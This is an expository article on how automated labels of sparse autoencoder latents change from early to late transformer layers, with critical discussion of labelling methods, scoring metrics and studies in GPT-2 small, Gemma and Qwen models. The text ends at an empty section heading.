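# How automated labels of sparse autoencoder latents change from early to late transformer layers

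## Layers, dictionaries, labels and the scores given to labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a vector from inside a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. A latent is active on some stretches of text and inactive on nearly all others, and a reader can often say what the active stretches have in common. For example, they may all contain the word "completely" or all concern credit ratings. One dictionary may hold a million latents, far too many for people to label, so researchers have a second language model read text where each latent is active and write a short label.

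Language models process text through a stack of layers. Researchers can train a separate dictionary at every layer, label all of them in the same way, and compare the labels from the input end to the output end. They usually expect early labels to name words and word forms, later ones to name categories and topics, and those near the output to describe what the model is about to write. Whether this is right depends a good deal on how the labels are produced and what a high score for a label means.

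### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a surname such as Ocasio-Cortez can take seven. The model first looks up a vector for each token in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry. From then on, each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The tokens with the highest logits are the most likely to come next.

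*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. It numbers layers from 0, the first block after the embedding, so the last layer of a 42-layer model is layer 41.

This design gives some reason to expect a shift with depth. For example, at the word "Supreme" in a news story, the vector at the bottom of the stack does little more than identify that token, but by the top it has to make "Court" a likely next token. The vector's contents must change in between, though the design does not determine where or how abruptly.

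### How a dictionary splits a vector

Let $x$ be a vector of $n$ numbers from the model. An SAE with $M$ latents, where $M$ is much larger than $n$, consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$. The encoder takes the dot product of this row with $x$, adds a bias, and passes the sum through $\sigma$, which sets most values to zero. The output is $f_i(x)$, the activation of the latent on this token. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, written $d_i$, is the decoder direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is $b_{dec}$ plus the sum of each active latent's decoder direction multiplied by its activation.

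The function $\sigma$ comes in two common versions. JumpReLU, which Lieberum and colleagues use, leaves a value alone if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and sets it to zero otherwise: with a threshold of 0.5, a value of 2.0 stays 2.0 and a value of 0.3 becomes 0. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values on each token and drops the rest. So TopK activates the same number of latents everywhere, while under JumpReLU the number can vary from token to token. For JumpReLU, Lieberum and colleagues train with the loss

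$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

where the second term counts the active latents. The average of that count over many tokens is the L0 of the dictionary, and a larger $\lambda$ brings it down at the price of a worse reconstruction. The number $M$ is the width.

The *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries for Qwen3-8B (Qwen Team, 2026) represent a vector of 4,096 numbers with 50 or 100 latents out of about 64,000. With 50, each latent would fire on fewer than one token in a thousand if all latents fired equally often. In practice their rates differ, and one latent labeled "explaining concepts and structures" on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries and their labels, fires on 3.5% of tokens.

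*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to read a latent, one for each of its directions. The encoder view concerns which inputs activate the latent, and the decoder view concerns the directions it writes. A standard way to put the decoder direction into words is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as the research group EleutherAI did in a July 2024 post. The product gives every vocabulary entry a number, and the entries with the highest numbers are the tokens the latent promotes. For the latent just mentioned, they include "Explained", "Basics" and "Revisited". The multiplication leaves out what later layers do with the direction. This matters little close to the output, where few layers remain, but at an early layer the promoted tokens may be a poor guide to how the latent affects the model's predictions.

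### Suites with a dictionary at every layer

Before Gemma Scope came out in August 2024, it was hard to compare layers within a fairly large model, because work on more modern models had normally used residual-stream dictionaries at only one layer, as Lieberum and colleagues note. Four released suites now make this comparison easier.

| Suite | Models | Widths available at every layer | Places in each layer | Source |
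|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers) | 16k and 65k for 2B; 16k and 131k for 9B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 32k and 128k | The same three, plus transcoders | He and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | 16k and 256k | The same three, plus transcoders | McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2* |
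| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models (24 to 64 layers) | 32k to 128k, depending on the model | Residual stream only | the Qwen Team |

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input.

The first Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. It also includes SAEs for Gemma 2 27B, but only at layers 10, 22 and 34. In Gemma Scope 2, the widest SAEs, with a million latents, cover only four selected layers per model, so a study of every layer has to use intermediate widths. The Qwen Team trained its SAEs on base models, except for Qwen3.5-27B, where it used the instruction-tuned version. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly fills this gap with a newer suite that covers every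 layer of instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, at the attention and MLP outputs as well as on the residual stream. The Qwen Team's layer numbers are one higher than Gemma Scope's would be, running from 1 to 28 in a 28-layer model rather than from 0 to 27.

All of these suites supply latents, but most public labels are on Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia, users can search 50,000,000 latents and vectors there, including by label text, but this figure doesn't show how many have labels. The best documented batch of labels comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025). Together with Neuronpedia, Paulo and colleagues released labels for Gemma Scope's dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B, covering the residual stream at widths 16k and 131k and the MLP output at 16k. Across 42 layers, the residual-stream dictionaries contain about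 6.2 million latents and the MLP dictionaries about 0.7 million. The number of usable labels must be lower, because some latents never fire in the text sample used for labelling. At width 131k, this happened to about 15% of the latents in a layer. Paulo and colleagues also released labels for Llama 3.1 8B, but these are for their own 262k-latent dictionaries, not Llama Scope's.

Labeling is less uniform for the other suites. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) has its own pages on Neuronpedia, and Neuronpedia's *qwen3.5-9b* page lets users search labels for Qwen-Scope. Neuronpedia also has labels for Llama Scope latents, including some requested by individual users, so coverage grows partly on demand. One latent at layer 17 of Llama Scope has two labels. GPT-4o mini wrote "sentences that explain the purpose of a document". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a different prompt, wrote a sentence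 of more than twenty words about instructional text that guides readers and often comes before educational content. The two labels broadly agree in meaning, but a program that sorted labels by length or vocabulary might well classify them differently.

### From activations to a label

Paulo and colleagues used a typical procedure. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of web text in stretches of 256 tokens and recorded where each latent fired and how strongly. For each latent, they then picked 40 passages of 32 tokens each. They gave these to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with markers around the active tokens and a list of activation strengths after each passage, and instructed it to describe concisely what the passages share. Labelling a million latents this way cost about $200 at the prices of the time.

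The label depends on which 40 passages the explainer is given. For one latent, the passages with the strongest activations led to a label about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths led to a looser label, covering buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff" and the television character Buffy. The looser label described the latent better: scorers using it were right in 93% of detection trials, compared with 74% for the narrow one. For another latent, the narrower label scored higher. Its strongest passages were all about food and leftovers, and a label describing that theme scored 0.89, while a mixed sample led to a label about prepositions, articles and words of possession, which scored 0.54, barely above guessing. Even at the same layer and in the same dictionary, a study that samples only the strongest activations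 will therefore tend to produce labels about specific concepts, while one that samples the whole range will produce more labels that are vague or about grammar.

Passage length also affects the labels. Paulo and colleagues expect that 32-token passages will not capture latents that stay active over longer contexts, and they leave those latents for future work. If such latents are more common at some depths, labels will be worse there because the passages are too short, and only indirectly because of the latents themselves.

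Differences in L0, the average number of latents active per token, also make layers harder to compare, even within a single suite. The 131k dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues used for Gemma 2 9B have an L0 of 30 at layer 0 and 66 at layer 6. The difference is not large, but a layer with about twice as many active latents divides up its vector somewhat differently.

### What the explainer gets to see

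An explainer given only activating text can describe only the input side of a latent, meaning what makes it fire. It may infer the output side from the words that happen to follow, but it has no direct evidence. EleutherAI found an example in Pythia, a family of small open models. Given only the activating text, the explainer labeled one latent "Various function words and punctuation marks." After it was also given the tokens the latent promotes, such as "her", "she" and "herself", it revised the label to include female pronouns.

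Neuronpedia has several label types, which differ in whether the explainer sees the tokens that a latent promotes. The first two types use only the input side. In *oai_token-act-pair*, which follows the method that OpenAI published in 2023 for single neurons, the explainer gets tokens paired with their activation values. In *np_max-act*, it gets the token with the strongest activation and 24 tokens around that point, and its answer must be short. The *np_max-act-logits* type adds the ten tokens that the latent promotes most. Promoted tokens also appear in *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a May 2025 revision of the OpenAI method, and in *np_acts-logits-general*, which gives the explainer fewer instructions and relies more on its intelligence.

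Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, uses transcoder latents from Gemma 2 2B to explain why the site added promoted tokens. The older method described one latent at layer 21 as a mix of locations, political words and code. The latent's promoted tokens were all cities, and its new label is "cities". The older method labelled another latent, at layer 20, "citation numbers". The new prompt also lists the tokens that come immediately after the peak token, and in every sampled passage that token was "8", so the new label is "say 8". This latent's promoted tokens had nothing to do with the number, so the evidence for an output role came from the text, one position after where the older method had looked.

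Neuronpedia's use of this method complicates comparisons by depth. Lin ran it on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders, the last ten of 26 layers, and those labels became the default in one of the site's tools. Anyone who counted "say" labels by layer among the tool's default labels could find a sharp rise in the later layers, and some or all of it would come from the change of prompt at layer 16. Latents with output roles may well be more common in those layers, which is presumably why Lin chose them, but labels can only be evidence of that if the same prompt produced them at every depth.

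Labels can also fail for reasons unrelated to the latents. In a recent *np_acts-logits-general* entry for a latent at layer 5 of Gemma 3 27B, the stored label is hundreds of words of rambling deliberation by the explainer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which never reached an answer. Another label from the same batch is just "M". Any count of label kinds needs a rule for handling such entries.

### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

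A label is a claim about a latent, and the common scores test it by measuring how well another language model, the scorer, makes predictions from the label alone.

For a detection score, the scorer classifies whole passages by whether the latent is active anywhere in them. Suppose that a scorer with a certain label accepts 80 of 100 activating passages and 20 of 100 non-activating ones. It classifies 80% of each group correctly, so its balanced accuracy, the mean of the two rates, is 0.80. Taking the mean matters when the groups differ in size. EleutherAI tested each latent with 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages, so a scorer that accepted every passage would be right 50 times in 70, or 71%. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues checked this baseline by attaching random labels to latents, and the median score was 0.51.

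The score measures how well a label separates two groups of passages that the experimenter has given equal weight. Most latents fire very rarely, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that the label can be used to find a latent's activations in ordinary text. If one passage in a thousand activates the latent in our example, then among 1,000 ordinary passages the scorer would accept the activating passage with a probability of 0.8, along with about 200 that do not activate the latent.

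Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens rather than whole passages. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. In EleutherAI's version, 50 passages have correct marks and 20 have marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens. A scorer that accepts 45 of the 50 and wrongly accepts 4 of the 20 gets (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85. Detection and fuzzing scores can differ widely. Paulo and colleagues report a latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B with a fuzzing score of 0.9 and a detection score of 0.43. Its label is "Verbs that link a subject to additional information ..." A scorer can easily agree that this label fits when "is needed" is marked, but nearly every passage contains a verb like that, so the label doesn't help the scorer tell which passages activate the latent.

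Simulation, the oldest of the three scores, requires the most from the scorer, which has to predict an activation value for every token. The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values. For example, suppose a latent fires only on the third token of a six-token passage, with strength 1, and the scorer predicts 1 on the fourth token and 0 elsewhere. Both sequences have mean 1/6 and variance 5/36. They are never non-zero on the same token, so their covariance is 0 − 1/36, and their correlation is (−1/36) / (5/36) = −0.2. Under detection, the same scorer would have correctly said that the passage activates the latent.

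Something similar happens with a "say 8" latent, which fires on the token before the 8. If the explainer labels it only "the number 8", a scorer will place the activation one token too late. This will lower the simulation score but may not affect the detection score. So if output roles do become more common in later layers, simulation and detection could give different results for the same layers without either being wrong. Scores can also disagree for more ordinary labels. A label at layer 8 about URLs with query parameters has a fuzzing score of 0.97 but a simulation score of 0.19, because the simulating model has to predict which part of the URL the latent responds to.

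Across 800 labels from four layers, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings of the labels, at 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Detection and fuzzing are probably popular at least as much for their price as for these results. With Llama 70B as scorer, 100,000 latents cost about $590 for detection and $680 for fuzzing, while simulation costs $3,600 in its cheaper form and $18,700 in the form that works with any commercial model. The same paper introduces an intervention score for a latent's effect on the model's output, which measures how much easier the label is to predict from text generated while the latent is altered.

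My biggest worry about using any of the first three to study depth would be the choice of counterexamples.

 

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but if the inactive passages are drawn at random from the web, hardly any will contain "stop", so the label will score almost perfectly. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random counterexamples can't show whether a latent responds to a token in general or only in a particular context. This is a problem for comparing layers, because that distinction is supposed to account for much of the difference between early and later ones.

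Some evidence for that difference does not involve labels. EleutherAI took a random sample of 1,000 latents from the odd-numbered layers of GPT-2 and picked out those that respond to no more than twenty distinct tokens. It then put each of these tokens among 19 random ones, so that no sensible context remained, and checked whether the latent still fired. A substantial portion of latents in the earlier layers were independent of context by this test. One would expect explainers to give such latents labels that name a word, and to mention context more often in later layers. The test does not show whether the kinds of label do change in this way, or whether the scores reflect it.

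## Structured labels by layer in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Before language models could write labels, people sorted a model's units by hand. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) randomly chose ten neurons from the MLP of each layer in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They collected the 25 sentence openings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and classed each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated phrase, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

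Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more prominent in layers 10 to 16. A neuron in layer 1 fired on text ending in "substitutes". One in layer 6 fired on military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 fired on sentences about television shows that had no particular word in common. In a test that did not depend on the students' judgment, Geva and colleagues deleted the last token from the top examples of 1,600 neurons. This changed the activations less in the upper layers. The hand-read sample was small, at 160 neurons, and only one student read each. The students found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average, so many neurons had no single description to compare.

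An explainer can label tens of thousands of SAE latents, which usually have a narrower meaning than neurons, but the labels are hard to sort. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, where two latents in different layers both fire on the token "Advertisement". An explainer labelled one "the word Advertisement" and the other "advertisement markers", so sorting by wording would suggest a difference between layers that does not exist. The length of a label is not much help either. For a latent that fires on "54", the explainer wrote a long sentence about years, times and numeric references to events. Boggust and colleagues therefore had the explainer write labels in a small formal language, so that a program could count the parts of each one.

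### The label language

The language has three basic parts, or primitives. A symbol matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color". A lexeme matches a word in any of its forms, so `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring". A field matches members of a category, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

The explainer can also combine primitives. A context restricts a pattern to text on some topic, so `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies". A sequence matches one pattern directly followed by another, as in `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`. An alternation, written with a vertical bar, matches either of two patterns, and a question mark makes a pattern optional. Boggust and colleagues settled on these components by examining thousands of latents on Neuronpedia, from several models and many layers,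 until the language could describe every latent they examined.

In their ICLR 2026 slides, Boggust and colleagues show a latent that fires on "run" in a passage about running a scam and on "running" in one about running wild. The explainer must first check whether the marked text is the same string every time. The strings differ but are forms of one verb, so the label is `[:lexeme run:]`. The passages share no topic, so the explainer adds no context, and the label has one component.

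Another latent in the slides fires on forms of "cover", and all its passages are about journalists. Its label, `@{:context journalism:}[:lexeme cover:]`, has two components. The example of a complex latent has three components, `[:symbol born:] [:field location:] [:field date:]`, and matches "born" followed by a place and a date, as in the first line of a biography. Symbols, lexemes, fields and contexts each count as one component, however they are joined.

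A label that describes a sequence does not show which part of the sequence the latent fires on. For example, a label for "born" followed by a place and a date could describe either a latent that fires on "born" or one that fires on the date. These latents would be quite different, because a model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "born" cannot depend on the date.

### 1,000 latents in every layer

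Boggust and colleagues compared labels across layers in three sets of residual-stream dictionaries, labelling 1,000 latents per layer in each set. One set is for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, and has 24,576 latents per dictionary. The other two are the 16k and 65k Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

For each latent, the explainer, GPT-4o mini, received the ten passages that activated it most strongly. Each passage was 32 tokens long and centred on the peak activation, with marks around all text where the activation exceeded 30% of the latent's maximum. The prompt defined the language in a few lines and gave four worked examples. It instructed the explainer to use the fewest components that describe the pattern precisely, and to add a context only when all the passages shared a topic that the label did not already imply.

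Labels have more components on average in later layers. Labels with a single primitive are most common in early layers, while combinations, especially sequences and alternations, become more common later. Lexemes also become less common and fields more common. Boggust and colleagues chart these changes and describe them in words but don't state how large they are.

The decline of lexemes and the rise of fields fit the idea that labels move from word forms to categories. But words don't necessarily disappear from later labels. Sequences and alternations become more common, and these may still consist largely of exact words, in a particular order or in a list. The example of a complex label, for instance, includes the symbol "born".

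The explainer, prompt and number of passages were the same at every layer, so a change of prompt cannot have produced this trend. The Gemma results also cover autoencoders of two widths. The results page from Boggust and colleagues lists 25,990 and 25,957 structured labels for the two Gemma sets, or nearly 1,000 per layer in each set across 26 layers. It lists only 1,838 labels by the same explainer for GPT-2 small, so outsiders have much less material there for rechecking the trend in that model.

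### Does a longer label mean a more complex latent?

Boggust and colleagues treat the number of components as a proxy for complexity and conclude that latents become more complex deeper in the model. But a label can have many components for other reasons, some of which may also vary with depth.

In a separate test, Boggust and colleagues took five latents from each layer of GPT-2 small and labelled each one five times, using a different random sample of activating passages each time. The structured labels were identical only 33.6% of the time. Labels from two plain-language methods matched less often, at 12.2% and 0%, although plain language also allows many more ways to word the same idea.

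Some of these disagreements change the number of components counted in a label. For example, the language has no rule about capital letters, so the explainer sometimes writes `[:symbol fruit:]` and sometimes `[:symbol fruit:]|[:symbol Fruit:]`. The longer version has twice as many components and counts as an alternation. But random variation largely averages out over 1,000 latents. If the counts in a layer had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of their mean would be $2/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.06. The errors would produce a false trend only if they lengthened labels more in later layers than in early ones.

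Incoherent latents could have that effect. When a latent mixes unrelated concepts, the explainer often produces a list. Boggust and colleagues print one that starts with "by", an opening parenthesis, "last" and "then", and ends with an arrow. A few such lists can raise the average considerably. Suppose that 950 labels in a layer average 2 components and the other 50 have 20 each. The mean is then (950 × 2 + 50 × 20) / 1000 = 2.9, even though nearly all the latents are as simple as before. The falling share of single-primitive labels is better evidence, since 50 bad labels could lower it by at most five percentage points. But that share would not be good evidence either if a large fraction of later latents were incoherent, or fired on so many tokens that their top ten passages had little in common.

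Comparing scores across layers could separate these cases. If long labels in later layers scored as well as short ones in early layers, the length would probably reflect something real about the latents. But the mean scores Boggust and colleagues report combine all layers. For detection, the structured labels average 0.81 in GPT-2 small and 0.79 in both Gemma sets, against 0.85 or 0.86 for the better plain-language method. They describe this as "on par", which seems a little generous for a gap of five to seven points. The gap is also large enough that a group of later latents could have labels that are both long and wrong. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-4o left the scores much the same on 520 GPT-2 latents, but they did not check whether it changed the component counts.

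I find the missing output side a more serious problem.

 

The explainer's input did not include the tokens a latent promotes. Suppose a latent fires wherever the next word is likely to be "part". A description of its inputs may have to list several phrases, each adding at least one component to the label, while "say part" would describe its role in two words. Geva and colleagues found a neuron much like this in layer 15 of their model. The next word was "part" in 92% of its top 50 examples, one of which ends "owing in large". If latents with such roles are more common near the output, labels will get longer there even when the roles are simple.

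One of the worked examples in the prompt shows how this can happen. Its passages contain "times the size", "times the existing number" and "times the rate", each after a number, and its sample label describes a number, then "times the", then an amount. In the last passage, the marked token is "the", so the model could not have processed "rate" when the latent fired. The amount in the label therefore describes the text that comes next, which the latent may help predict, but it counts as a third component of the input pattern.

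The count can also err in the other direction, because the text inside a field is free-form and an explainer that finds a good name for a broad topic will produce a short label. Another worked example in the prompt, `[:field human rights legislation:]`, has one component, the same as `[:symbol on:]`, though it is surely more abstract. The mix of symbols, lexemes and fields is therefore a useful second measure, and probably a better indicator of abstraction than the count.

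A latent can also get a long label because it responds to several unrelated tokens. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) labelled by hand the first 21 latents in the layer 8 dictionary of the same GPT-2 small set. They describe one as a collection of the single tokens "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf". In the structured language, its label would be an alternation of three symbols. It would have as many components as the label for "born", a place and a date, even though the latent needs no context. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest that common tokens get their own latents while rarer ones have to share. They also find that latents respond to fewer distinct tokens as a dictionary gets wider. The length of an alternation may therefore depend partly on dictionary size, so it would help to see the trend for alternations separately before interpreting it as growing complexity.

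### Evidence that does not use the labels

Dooms and Wilhelm also looked directly at activations and report that latents in early layers most commonly activate on single tokens, and those in later layers on token pairs. They attribute this to attention, which has by then brought in information from earlier positions, and to many common words taking more than one token. They state the finding in one sentence and give no counts by layer.

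A more detailed test compares layers 5 and 10 of GPT-2 small, using dictionaries that Dooms and Wilhelm trained themselves. For each strongly activating latent, they took the passage that activated it most and fed the model only its last token, then its last two, and so on until the latent fired. Latents at layer 5 fired on very short endings, while some at layer 10 needed longer ones. The test covers only two layers and one passage per latent, but it used no explainer, so the difference can't be due to the wording of a prompt or the rules of a label language.

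This supports the claim that later latents depend on more of the preceding text. It supports the component count less directly, because a symbol can hold a whole phrase, and a latent that needs the pair "times the" may still get a label with one component. Also, a pair of tokens that just spells out one word is no more abstract than a single token.

The same work suggests that the shift is far from complete at layer 8, two thirds of the way through the model. Of the 21 latents that Dooms and Wilhelm labelled by hand there, nine respond to a single word or word fragment, such as "told", "With" or "Ste". Across the whole dictionary, 76% of latents fire on at least one token given on its own. The remaining 24% include some that did not respond to any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings. The vectors themselves often stay close to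 the current token, even in the last layer. In every model and layer tested, the final vector of more than 20% of passages was closer to the vector for the same token processed alone than to the vector for any other token.

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute much of this to how SAEs learn. In ordinary text, some short token sequences are millions of times more frequent than others, so a dictionary can reduce its average error a great deal by reserving latents for the frequent ones. They estimate that 35% to 45% of latents in dictionaries like these mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. To counter this, they add a table with one learned vector per vocabulary entry:

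$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

Here $t$ is the current token. The table supplies what the token alone would predict, and the latents represent the rest. In these dictionaries, fewer than 5% of latents fire on any single token. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents per dictionary for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep semantics, and the mean rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK dictionaries at layer 8. They call these scores preliminary, and 20 latents is a very small sample. But the model and layer are the same in both cases, so the comparison suggests that the share of word labels at a given depth partly reflects the training method.

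In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to a newer model. They argue that reconstructing one token at a time rewards a dictionary for encoding wording and formatting as well as meaning, all of which compete for a limited number of active latents. They trained dictionaries on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. A standard dictionary reconstructed the vector at each token, and another reconstructed the average vector over a span of 32 to 512 tokens. Both had 65,536 latents and were trained on the same billion tokens of text.

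Wang and colleagues then drew 1,000 random latents from each dictionary. For each latent, they gave a judge, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten strongly activating passages from different documents. A latent passed if at least six of its passages shared a semantic or functional concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern, was enough to explain them. The pass rate was 17.2% in the standard dictionary and 34.8% in the averaged one.

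An increase is unsurprising, because averaging over dozens of tokens removes most of what identifies any one of them. A token-level latent, such as one for "told", may still correctly represent something in the vector, even if few people would find it interesting. The comparison strengthens the case that a layer's labels depend on what its dictionary learned to reconstruct. However, Wang and colleagues tested only one layer, so they cannot show whether the tendency toward surface detail varies with depth. If it is about equally strong in every layer, it would lower the share of topic labels throughout without creating the trend that Boggust and colleagues found.

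## Following latents from one layer to the next

Boggust and colleagues compared the mix of labels in each layer, but they did not link individual latents across layers. The mix could shift because latents for exact words drop out and unrelated latents for topics take their place, or because the same concepts continue into later layers and become broader or narrower. To tell these apart, researchers have to match latents between the layers' dictionaries. They can't match them by number, because latent 500 in layer 3 is unrelated to latent 500 in layer 4.

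Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched latents by when they fire. They ran 10 million tokens of text through GPT-2 small and compared every latent with every latent in the next layer, about six billion pairs. To interpret the latents, they used Neuronpedia's labels, which GPT-3.5 had written.

### Four measures for a pair of latents

Balcells and colleagues count a latent as active on a token if its activation is at least 20% of its maximum. In a pair of latents, they call the one in the earlier layer upstream and the other downstream. Sufficiency is how often the downstream latent is active when the upstream one is. Necessity is how often the upstream latent is active when the downstream one is. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. Pearson correlation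 uses the actual activation values, without the 20% cutoff.

Suppose that an upstream latent fires on the word "evidence" in any context, and a downstream latent fires on it mainly in court reports. The counts over 10 million tokens might look like this:

| | Downstream active | Downstream inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream active | 95 | 205 |
| Upstream inactive | 5 | 9,999,695 |

Sufficiency is 95/300, or 0.32, and necessity is 95/100, or 0.95. Jaccard similarity is 95/305, or 0.31. If all activations were equally strong, the Pearson correlation would be 0.55. Under that assumption, the correlation for rare latents like these is close to the square root of the product of sufficiency and necessity, so it approaches 1 only when both do.

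### How many latents pass through

Balcells and colleagues say that a latent "passes through" if it has a Pearson correlation of at least 0.95 with some latent in the next layer. A latent with no such match in the next layer "disappears", and one with no such match in the previous layer "appears". More than half of the latents appear and disappear at each layer, and this share increases to 80% in the later layers.

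These figures are weaker evidence for replacement than they look, because the threshold is so high that little except near-copies passes it. In the example above, the general "evidence" latent would count as disappearing and the court latent as new, even though the second is a narrower version of the first. The figures therefore include both true replacement and concepts that changed between layers.

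The way Balcells and colleagues chose the threshold may also have inflated the counts of new latents. An experimenter started at 0.5, looked at random pairs near the current threshold, judged from the GPT-3.5 labels whether the two latents seemed equivalent, and adjusted the threshold accordingly. If GPT-3.5 had described two equivalent latents differently, the experimenter would have raised the threshold, and more latents would have counted as new.

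A latent could also seem to disappear because the next dictionary fails to represent it. Its contribution would then remain in the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the dictionary misses. Balcells and colleagues searched this error along the latent's old decoder direction and found no sign of it. They suggest that these latents split or merged. However, their test would miss a latent whose direction had changed between the two layers.

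### Combinations and specialisation

Some later latents behave roughly like logical combinations of earlier ones. Balcells and colleagues looked for approximate ANDs by searching for downstream latents with two upstream latents that each had a necessity of at least 0.999. One such latent in layer 2 is labeled "mentions of the country Estonia". It almost never fires unless two latents in layer 1 both fire, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia.

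For approximate ORs, they required a sufficiency of at least 0.999 instead. One layer 0 latent covers organisations with "Life" in their name, and another covers terms such as MetLife Stadium and Half-Life. When either fires, a layer 1 latent for the term "Life" nearly always fires too. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Life" with and without a space before it, so the later latent probably merges two tokens for one word. That would be a small step from exact strings toward words, but hardly a step toward topics.

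These relationships are looser than real logic gates. High necessity shows that the Estonia latent rarely fires unless both of the others do, but a true AND would also fire whenever they both did. Balcells and colleagues give examples but no count, and their examples of these two kinds all come from layers 0 to 4.

They also found latents that become more specialised, using an algorithm that groups closely linked latents. A latent in layer 2 fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one in layer 4 specialises in court evidence. A general latent for "special" in layer 5 leads to one in layer 7 for "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials. In the structured labels of Boggust and colleagues, each of these steps would add a context to a word, so the labels would get longer, as they do in later layers, without losing any concept. But again there is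 no count of these cases, so it is unclear how much of the trend specialisation could explain.

### The labels along one chain

The clearest published example of a latent that passes through is a chain for "panic":

| Layer | Label by GPT-3.5 | Correlation with the next latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Terms related to panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1 | Phrases related to feelings of intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
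| 2 | instances of the word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3 | Words related to feelings of fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4 | Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
| 5 | Words related to the concept of panic | 0.96 |

These latents fire on almost the same tokens, but anyone sorting them by label would probably file layer 2 under exact words and its neighbours under emotions. The layer 0 label also covers more than its latent can represent. In this set of dictionaries, layer 0 is the vector before the first block, which contains only the token and its position, so the latent can't detect a theme of anxiety in the surrounding text.

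The changes in these labels more likely come from variation in wording than from drift in the latents. Explainers often give one latent different labels on different runs, and the labels here show no steady shift in meaning, with the last close in meaning to the first. Some drift is still possible even though every step is a close match, because the five correlations from layer 0 to layer 5 guarantee an overall correlation of only about 0.64.

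Other labels are wrong. GPT-3.5 labelled a layer 3 latent "names followed by a country or position", but Balcells and colleagues found that it fires on "aur". The matching latent in layer 4, which has a correlation of 0.998 with it, is correctly labelled "the word 'aur'". Someone reading only the labels would conclude that a category had turned into an exact word, the reverse of the expected shift. Errors like this make labels a poor way to follow any single latent.

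Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, matched latents in GPT-2 small by decoder direction and scored how similar the labels in each pair were in meaning. The mean score was 0.68 for the pairs with the closest directions and 0.16 for those with the least close. In Gemma 2 2B, the means were 0.61 and 0.32.

This suggests that labels carry over when directions do, but the large majority of the closest pairs were latents for single names, such as "Cruz" and "Scott". An explainer has far fewer ways to describe a name than to describe a concept like panic. Some of the agreement between labels may therefore reflect the kind of latent rather than how well its meaning was preserved.

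### Different patterns in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

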